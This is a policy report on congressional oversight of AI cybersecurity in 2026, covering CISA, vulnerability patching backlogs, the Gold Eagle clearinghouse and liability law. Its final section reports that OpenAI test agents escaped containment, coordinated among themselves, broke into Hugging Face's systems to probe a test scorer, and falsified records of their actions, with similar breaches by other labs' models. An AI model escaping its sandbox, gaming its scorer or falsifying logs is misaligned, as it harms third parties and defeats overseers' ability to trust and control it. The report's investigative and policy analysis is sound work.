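If officials defied the subpoena, the House could hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute them, and it normally declines when the president has claimed privilege. The House could instead sue to enforce the subpoena, but that can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021, after a new administration had taken office. At the rate of growth AISI estimated in February,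 the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about forty times longer during a delay of that length. A subpoena is therefore more useful as a threat to make an agency negotiate than as a way to force officials to testify.

### One agency out of six

Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) lists six bodies involved in the classified tests and the framework. Only CISA answers mainly to the Homeland Security Committee, so Andy Ogles can expect an answer when he asks CISA what it did with early access to a model. But if he asks the NSA why it designated the model, the Treasury which companies receive the clearinghouse's warnings, or Commerce about its export order, each can refer him to another committee. The agencies would not be refusing to answer Congress as a whole, but the subcommittee would still not know whether a warning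 from the NSA's testers had reached CISA.

The subcommittee could make more use of its authority over CISA by having Ogles ask the agency for the framework's text. CISA presumably has a copy because it helped prepare the framework, and Protect Democracy did not include the agency in its lawsuit. CISA's acting director might answer that the document belongs to the White House, but would have to say so to the committee responsible for the agency. Garbarino could also write jointly with the committees that oversee the Treasury and the NSA, as he did with the House Select Committee on China for the investigation of Chinese models. A joint letter would make it harder for each agency to say that another is responsible.

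Minority-party members of a committee can ask officials to testify but cannot compel them on their own, even if the committee oversees the officials' agency. On 8 June, Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the Treasury, called on Treasury Secretary Bessent to testify about AI risks to the financial system (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

### Ogles's promise to watch CISA

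On 4 June, Ogles said the subcommittee would "watch closely" how CISA carried out its part of the order. In the opening statement published by the House Homeland Security Committee, he said he would look at whether CISA used early access to models to produce practical guidance and fix flaws for the operators of critical infrastructure. This is a good test because it concerns results and is clearly within the subcommittee's authority.

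The framework was ready in early August, and from then on Ogles could have asked CISA which models it had seen, for how long, and what it had told a water utility as a result. But the subcommittee's next public hearing on frontier AI is on 10 December, 189 days after he made the promise, and it has no witness from CISA.

Ogles promised to watch how CISA carried out a public order, but the subcommittee has so far produced little that would let a hospital or a utility judge CISA's performance. He or his staff may have questioned CISA in private, and summer recess and an election campaign took up much of the time. Written questions to CISA after the December hearing would be a modest start, though the answers may arrive after Ogles has lost the chair.

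### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of the House in January. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, they promised to investigate AI companies and propose new rules for them (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws were inadequate.

When Democrats win a majority, the senior Democrat on a committee normally becomes its chair. That would make Thompson chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, a post he has held twice before, and Ramirez the obvious candidate to lead the subcommittee, though the party still has to confirm its choices. Committees adopt new rules in January. If the current rule on subpoenas continues, the power to issue them will pass from Garbarino to Thompson, and Ramirez will need his help to use it, as Ogles needed Garbarino's.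 With Thompson's approval, she will be able to call CISA's leaders as witnesses.

The Senate is changing hands too. In a letter of 19 November about the choice of majority leader, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats and proposed a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Three of the senators who wrote to the administration this year are now in line to lead the committees that oversee the agencies involved: Warner for the NSA, Warren for the Treasury, and Cantwell for NIST and CAISI. Officials who could ignore the senators' letters in October would take a greater risk by ignoring them in February, when the senators could back the same questions with a subpoena.

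The president can still veto a reporting duty or a condition on funding, and 56 senators are well short of the two thirds needed to override him, so Democrats would have to put such measures in bills he wants to sign. The election strengthens subpoenas and hearings most, because they don't need his signature.

A new chair could also get information about the framework from the companies. The firms at the White House meeting in August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), so they presumably know its terms and may have copies or notes. A company cannot claim executive privilege, though the White House could try to intervene, and classified passages would need protection. Democrats have mostly talked about investigating how companies secure their own models. If they also ask those companies what the government required of them, they might learn the framework's terms sooner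 than by suing the White House.

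## From a discovered flaw to a repaired system

Andy Ogles promised to judge CISA partly by the repairs it brings about. After a model finds a flaw, people still have to check it, report it, write a patch and install the patch before the system is repaired. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up the later steps.

### A flaw in wolfSSL

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that billions of devices use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed digital document that proves its identity, and the library checks the signature. The flaw could let a forged certificate pass this check. Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that, according to Anthropic, an attacker could have used to run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to a visitor.

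A model's finding is only a candidate until someone confirms it. Anthropic (2026) sends many of its candidates to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce the problem, rate its severity and write a report for the people who maintain the program's code. Finders usually keep the details secret for 90 days or until a patch is available, to give maintainers time to work on a repair before attackers learn of the flaw. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full details. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed them.

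The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch and an entry in the CVE list, the standard public register of known flaws. But wolfSSL is a component inside other products, so the maker of a router or a medical device has to build the repaired version into its own software, and then the device's owner has to install the update. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, so its figures don't measure whether those last two steps have happened.

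CISA has a part in most of this process, but it can give orders only at the end, and only to civilian federal agencies.

| Step | Who does most of the work | What CISA does |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers and companies, increasingly with AI | Scans agencies' internet-facing systems for weaknesses |
| Checking | Security firms and maintainers | Helps run a clearinghouse meant to weed out false and duplicate reports |
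| Disclosure | The finder and the maintainer | Hosts a system for private reports |
| Patch | The maintainer or software company | Can urge a repair but not order one |
| Warning | Software companies and CISA | Lists the flaws that attackers are using |
| Installation | The owner of each system | Sets deadlines for civilian agencies and advises everyone else |

Carnegie Mellon University hosted the reporting system, VINCE, from 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. On 17 September 2026, CISA replaced it with a version it hosts and manages itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026).

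### Warnings and deadlines

A Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail shows how little time there can be for the last two steps. The Linux security team received a report of it on 23 March 2026, and developers added a fix to the main version of Linux on 1 April. The flaw became public on 29 April. A working exploit appeared within 24 hours, while most versions of Linux released since 2017 were still vulnerable, according to UCLA (2026). CISA added Copy Fail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on 1 May, according to Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*, and CyberInsider reports that civilian agencies had until 15 May to repair it. An agency that met that deadline could still have been exposed for two weeks to an exploit that anyone could download.

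CISA started the catalog in 2021, alongside a directive that set deadlines for fixing the flaws it listed. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a new directive, Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) tells agencies to rank each flaw by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much damage a successful attacker could do. Agencies must repair the riskiest flaws quickly and may put off the others. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

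The directive does not bind contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that run government systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, does require cloud suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

WaterISAC, the organisation through which water utilities share security warnings, told them about the directive within a day in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026). Utilities are not required to follow the directive. Organisations often fail to repair even the flaws listed in the catalog. Tenable, a security company, cites a Verizon report that organisations fully repaired only 26% of catalog flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

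In September CISA also stopped publishing its weekly roundups of new vulnerabilities. *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) describes this as an attempt to help companies sort through an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports". A utility with one computer engineer probably loses little, since it could never have worked through the full list, but it now depends more on CISA's judgement about which flaws to fix first.

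### Cable's figures and the latest count

At the June hearing, Jack Cable told the subcommittee that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities through Mythos and that "only 6%" (about 90) had been fixed, according to Hendrix's transcript.

Cable took his figures from a public dashboard that Anthropic keeps. On 22 May, the dashboard showed 1,596 disclosed flaws, of which 97 had patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list.

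| Source and date of the count | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable's rounded figures | 1,500 | 90 | 6% | 1,410 |
| Anthropic, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% | 1,499 |
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% | 4,458 |

Cable had the percentage right, but he left out about 90 open flaws by rounding the total down. He also credited all of the discoveries to Mythos, although the dashboard includes discoveries by other Claude models. Neither error weakens his argument that flaws were being found faster than they were being fixed.

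Between May and November, the share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still open tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about 3.2 a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw is not worth repairing, for instance if it is in code that attackers can rarely reach. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell between October and November, partly because many reports turned out to be duplicates. The number of patches is also uncertain, because Anthropic can count only the ones it knows about. VulnCheck, a company that tracks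 vulnerabilities, found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report of the flaw.

### Why repairs lag behind

Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. The outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them (6,376) and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94%. Maintainers had received reports of 1,862 of the confirmed flaws. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

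The reports then wait for the maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to understand each flaw, change the code and make sure the change doesn't break products that rely on it. Paid staff help a great deal. Cable noted in written testimony that Mozilla released fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found in the Firefox browser, after 22 that an earlier Claude model had found. The maintainers of Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported only one new flaw from Mythos. Cable took the two cases as mixed evidence on whether each new model will keep finding more flaws. If well-maintained programs start to run out of undiscovered flaws, as Curl may be doing, the backlog could eventually shrink.

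New code works against that by adding more flaws to repair. According to Cable, programmers added 14 times as much code to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in 2026 as in 2025, much of it with AI's help. His company's data suggest that 13% of the changes made by AI coding agents contain a vulnerability. Cable sells a remedy for this problem, so the 13% figure needs an outside check, but even a much lower rate would produce many flaws at that volume.

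Attackers don't have to wait for these queues. In March, the security company Mandiant said that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

### What section 2 of the June order produced

Section 2 of the president's order of 2 June covers repairing and defending systems, and most of its tasks were due within 30 days. Section 3 covers testing models.

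| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems and the Defense Department's own systems | 2 July | The order asked for "appropriate and expeditious action" but no public document |
| Issue CISA directives and guidance to protect civilian agencies | 2 July | CISA issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June |
| Expand AI-based defensive tools and help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain them | 2 July | Unclear |
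| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 2 July | The White House announced it on 14 July |
| Look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | 2 July | Unclear |
| Expand a federal hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | Unclear |

CISA issued the directive eight days after the order and three weeks before its deadline, so its staff had probably already been drafting it. The clearinghouse became public 12 days after its deadline, but the White House (2026) said it had already begun to take in and rank reports by then.

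The tasks that could help rural hospitals and small utilities have produced the least. Directive 26-04 offers them advice, but the order also asked CISA to help them obtain tools. The grant review would not help them install patches, because the White House told budget officials to look for money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", which would pay for finding more flaws. The hiring task concerns federal jobs.

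### The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the administration's clearinghouse, coordinates companies but cannot order them to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, officials did not say which agency would run it from day to day or how they would protect the data. According to a CISA fact sheet of 14 August, CISA was helping to run it.

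Katie Moussouris, who founded the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote international standards for handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate searches only among "the people inside the tent". Researchers outside it will keep scanning what they like and reporting to maintainers directly. Industry has also started at least three coordination projects of its own. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at Cable's company, said there was "no need for the government to step in". His company sells security, but former government officials have also asked why the country needs another channel. Two days after the order, Chris Meserole told the subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions.

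Gold Eagle looks more useful for warning people about flaws than for finding them. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, while a software maintainer or a utility does not. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was an important job for the government. But in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that a central office cannot set one order of repairs that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

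Bennie Thompson objected at once to the Treasury's leading role. In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2026), he said that the work fell "squarely under CISA's responsibilities" and that the Treasury lacked the expertise. The Treasury does know the large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, but most of the repairs depend on software makers and researchers, who have worked with CISA and Carnegie Mellon for years.

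A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could "hit one bug jackpot". *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that bank regulators had to answer questions in the House on 1 December about a breach of a Treasury system. The breach could lead Gold Eagle's participants to ask how the Treasury protects their reports, even if it did not involve the programme.

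Moussouris recommended recording repair rates and times before the clearinghouse began operating, because otherwise "nobody will know if it helped". The subcommittee could ask CISA for those numbers. Publishing them would reveal nothing about an unrepaired flaw, so CISA would have little reason to keep them secret.

### CISA's capacity

CISA, the agency that is supposed to turn these reports into advice, has lost around 1,000 employees during the president's second term, according to Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*. It is trying to hire hundreds of people, but its latest budget proposal includes further cuts. Republicans in Congress have approved some of the earlier reductions and resisted others. The agency also lacked a permanent director when it issued its June directive, according to Inside Privacy.

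CISA's access to the strongest models has lagged too. In May the NSA was using Mythos but CISA reportedly was not, according to CyberScoop. The Commerce Department let some federal agencies use Mythos 5 in late June, but it is unclear whether CISA was among them. CISA helps design the government's tests of new models, but that role alone would not give its staff a model to search civilian agencies' software for flaws.

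CISA is also not on the AI task force that the president announced in October. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

On 21 September James Walkinshaw, joined by Thompson and Delia Ramirez, introduced the CISA Force Structure Assessment Act. The bill would require CISA to review whether it still has the people, training and certifications to do its work. The review would cover its help for infrastructure operators and state governments, its response to incidents, and the risks from AI and quantum computing. Congress has ordered similar reviews of military commands. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's estimate that CISA was about 600 people short did not show which skills were missing, but this review could. The review would not add staff, though, and a slow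 one could become a reason to delay hiring. The bill lapses in early January if it has not become law, but its sponsors' party will control the House by then.

### Two laws with expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats under its rules, and it exempts that information from public-records requests. A software maker deciding whether to tell Gold Eagle about an unrepaired flaw has good reason to care about both protections. Meserole's written testimony asked for clearer guidance on when the government might have to disclose information that a company had volunteered.

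The act lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it temporarily. The latest confirmed extension ran to 30 September 2026, so the protections apply in December only if Congress has extended them again. A House bill, H.R. 5079, would renew the act for ten years. Short extensions help Congress bargain with the administration, but they give cautious company lawyers a reason to advise against sharing.

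The other law, passed in 2021, created a grant programme for state and local cybersecurity, with $1 billion over four years. States must pass most of the money to local governments, which can spend it on needs such as replacing old equipment. Ogles sponsored the PILLAR Act to continue the programme for several more years, and the House passed it in November 2025. It then needed the Senate's approval, and the bill will lapse in early January if it has not become law. Renewal would not guarantee any particular sum, because Congress decides on the money separately. The programme mainly serves public bodies, such as a city's water department, so a private rural hospital generally cannot benefit.

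### Stronger models, safer software or more staff

Those who want to give more defenders access to strong models argue that attackers will soon have similar ones. Meserole said that AI agents can find and rank flaws, then write and test patches. Joyce described Google tools that write and apply patches automatically. Such automation may be the only way for software companies and maintainers to keep up with the flaw reports that other AI models produce. A small hospital gains less because it mostly runs commercial software whose code it cannot change, but a model could still help it identify which machines need an update. Joyce warned that a security team with an unranked list of thousands of flaws faces "immediate patch fatigue".

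Cable told the subcommittee that "we won't be able to patch our way out of this". In addition to security checks for AI coding tools, he wants Congress to fund a multi-billion-dollar nonprofit to rewrite and maintain important open-source software. Much of this work would convert old programs to "memory-safe" languages, which automatically prevent errors such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory. In his written statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Matthew Guariglia attributes at least 65% of software vulnerabilities to the lack of this protection. Most of the flaws Anthropic has publicly described are of the same kind. Cable said AI has cut the cost of some rewrites from millions of dollars to thousands.

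This is the most lasting remedy, but it would not have prevented the wolfSSL flaw, which was a mistake in checking certificates, not a memory error. It also does not help a pump controller that will run its current software for another ten years.

Stamos would start by restaffing CISA and rebuilding its relationships with infrastructure operators. Guariglia asked the government to pay for basic upkeep: accurate equipment lists, prompt updates and the retirement of systems that nobody maintains. Moussouris would use laws to make commercial software makers liable for flaws and public money to support open-source maintainers. Liability could push companies to repair flaws faster, but the laws would have to exempt volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing their work.

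More money and staff would probably reduce the danger to a small utility soonest. If organisations fully repair only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers are known to be using, attackers can carry out many break-ins without finding new flaws. An engineer who installs available patches would prevent more of these break-ins than a stronger model that finds more flaws to repair. Congress would still have to fund safer software at the same time, or the engineer will have more flaws to repair every year.

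### Flaws the government might keep

All of these remedies assume that whoever finds a flaw wants it repaired, but a spy agency may not. Guariglia's written statement cites the example of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that hostile governments and criminals later used.

Intelligence officials can answer that some secret flaws let them watch terrorists or foreign armies, and that the government has had a published procedure for weighing each case since 2017. Guariglia replies that AI has changed the balance. Different people have always tended to find the same flaw independently, and cheap AI searches make this more likely, so a secret flaw loses its value sooner and endangers more people in the meantime. Anthropic's own records support him. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported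 it.

The June order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director in forming the clearinghouse, but it doesn't specify whether the NSA may see reports of unrepaired flaws or use them for spying. It also sets no deadline for sending reports to the software's maintainers. Congress could require Gold Eagle to report every confirmed flaw to the maintainers within a fixed number of days, and forbid the NSA to use the flaw in the meantime.

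## What happens after an AI agent breaks into someone's systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it. The break-in led to two lawsuits, a Senate investigation and several bills, but it is unclear whether any federal agency investigated it.

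### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, could hack. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some got out, reached the internet and spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It said it had informed law enforcement and had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity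 failures* (2026).

Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI tested the same month, on their own computers. The safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, had slowed the company's analysis. A hospital would be much less likely to have another model ready.

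On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but didn't say when. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face published its post. If they are right, OpenAI did not discover on its own that it had lost control of its models.

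### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

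Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the test's answers. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not remove an agent's reason to investigate the scorer. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway.

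The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all small. Later investigators will have to check such records against other evidence.

The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the damage to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free AI model use. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern had affected some of their decisions about the text. A government investigator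 with legal powers would not need a developer's invitation.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether agents had deceived people and whether a particular part of a model's training had encouraged the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

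### Incidents at other companies

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. It blamed a configuration mistake that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), from the law firm Ballard Spahr.

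By late September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents and Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI had not disclosed either incident before the researchers did. Meta has also reported an incident, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, Associated Press, 2026).

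The known cases are therefore mostly those that a developer looked for and chose to reveal, or that an outsider happened to find. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at the Senate hearing in September that many incidents might never become public.

### Who had to be told

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, according to Newsroom America. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but an incident qualifies only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The agents' attempts to falsify their records were deceptive, but a state would still have to show that the deception had made a catastrophe more likely. These laws can therefore miss a break-in that does little damage but gives warning of a much worse one.

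The main federal reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires CISA to write a rule making certain companies in critical industries report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a draft in April 2024, and the legal deadline for the final rule passed in October 2025. The companies have no duty to report until a final rule takes effect. At the House Oversight hearing on 2 December 2026, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, described the law as still needing to be implemented. According to White, he said that without it, companies might report incidents only "in some soda straw way".

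Even a finished rule would fit the Hugging Face case poorly, because the 2022 law requires the company that experiences an incident to report it. Hugging Face might have had to report the attack, depending on its size and whether CISA considered it part of a critical industry. OpenAI might have had to report what the agents did to its own research systems, if the damage was serious enough. But the law does not clearly require a developer to report that its agent has broken into another company's systems.

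Two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents did not know that Claude had entered their systems, so they could not have reported it under any rule. Only Anthropic had the records that revealed the break-ins. Requiring developers to tell both CISA and the victim would cover such cases, but Congress would probably have to amend the 2022 law first.

### Who investigated

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The FBI's director has called autonomous attacks "the new frontier", according to Tucker, but the FBI is not known to have opened a case. A White House official said on 23 July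 that the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters (2026).

CISA could have used the findings to warn other companies, and CAISI could have studied the models, but neither agency has a clear legal duty to investigate an accident in a developer's laboratory. The voluntary framework for testing models before release might not have helped either. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after government tests, and the agents attacked Hugging Face two days later. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than its customers get, and it never intended to release the prototype. A review of the public version could therefore have missed the danger inside the company.

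California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th. No other government body is known to have used compulsory powers to get information about the incident.

### Letters and the "Rogue AI" hearing

Members of Congress responded quickly, though mostly with requests that OpenAI could refuse. On 3 August, the House's "cybersecurity committee" wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). The House has no committee by that name, and the description could fit either the Homeland Security Committee or the Oversight Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. It is unclear whether the briefing took place.

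Fifty-one House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain their incidents and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, Richard Blumenthal sent Altman a letter with a deadline of the 24th. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation the next day and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to Mitchell. Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

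Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, invited Altman to its 30 September hearing, "Rogue AI", but Altman declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Members may have learned a good deal in those meetings, but the public heard no testimony from OpenAI, which had run the test.

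METR's president, Chris Painter, described the investigation instead. He testified that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on the test, and that they had spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter was well informed about the agents, but his colleagues had not examined OpenAI's decisions after the attack, so the senators had no witness with direct knowledge of when OpenAI's staff first noticed the break-in or who had approved the test.

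Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked Congress to require independent evaluations while a developer is still training and using a model internally. This would cover the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, which a test tied to public release would miss. He also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable to people. When a senator asked how soon models would reason in a form people could not understand, he answered "minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen it.

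During the discussion, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, according to Liu. An AI system had pointed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment, then quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed the equipment's default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities could not monitor their networks properly and needed a clearer federal contact during an attack. A utility under attack has the same immediate needs whether a criminal sent the agent or it escaped from a laboratory.

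The senators disagreed about how much to regulate. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, warned that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents operate unchecked when it restricts the internet so heavily. Hawley broke with most of his party by calling for developers to pay for the damage their agents cause. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have since introduced a liability bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

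### Why the hacking law fits poorly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. No OpenAI employee told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. If one had, prosecutors would have a straightforward case.

Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must prove that defendants knew at the time the facts that made their access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, said he "would not be looking at" a charge under the current law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

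Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the defence gets weaker with each incident. The first developer could say it had not known that its agents might attack outsiders, but the fourth could not. This is a strong argument that later developers were careless, but a weaker one for a hacking charge, because a developer can know that an accident is possible without intending it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce something like a confession. A court may attribute an employee's intent to the company, but no court has decided whether a company can be responsible for an AI agent's "intent" in the same way.

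Cohen and colleagues propose a way around the problem. One part of the Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a developer could be reckless if it removes a model's safeguards, gives it hacking tasks and leaves it some connection to outside networks. But the word "recklessly" applies to the damage, so prosecutors would still have the difficult task of proving that the access was intentional.

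They also cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. A court upheld his conviction although he had not directed each step of its spread. However, Morris wrote and released a program designed to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI tried to contain its agents.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court recently found that when a customer sent the AI company Perplexity's agent to Amazon's website, the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the decision depends on the facts of the case and leaves other kinds of legal claim open. The decision may protect developers whose customers misuse an agent, but it would probably help OpenAI less, because OpenAI ran the agents itself.

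Section 4 of the June 2026 order directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Act against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally, including people who use agents to take data for a criminal purpose. This could lead to more prosecutions of criminals who use AI, but a president cannot change the elements of a crime by order, so the question of intent is unchanged. Cohen and colleagues still advise developers to record why they reduced a safeguard, what they did to contain the model and who approved the decision, and such records would also help investigators.

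Other laws depend less on intent.

| Legal route | Who can use it | What they must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, criminal case | Justice Department | Intentional access without authorisation | No person told the agents to break in |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, civil case | A victim with damage or losses | A violation of the same Act | The same question of intent |
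| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | An unfair or deceptive business practice | The commission has to choose to act |
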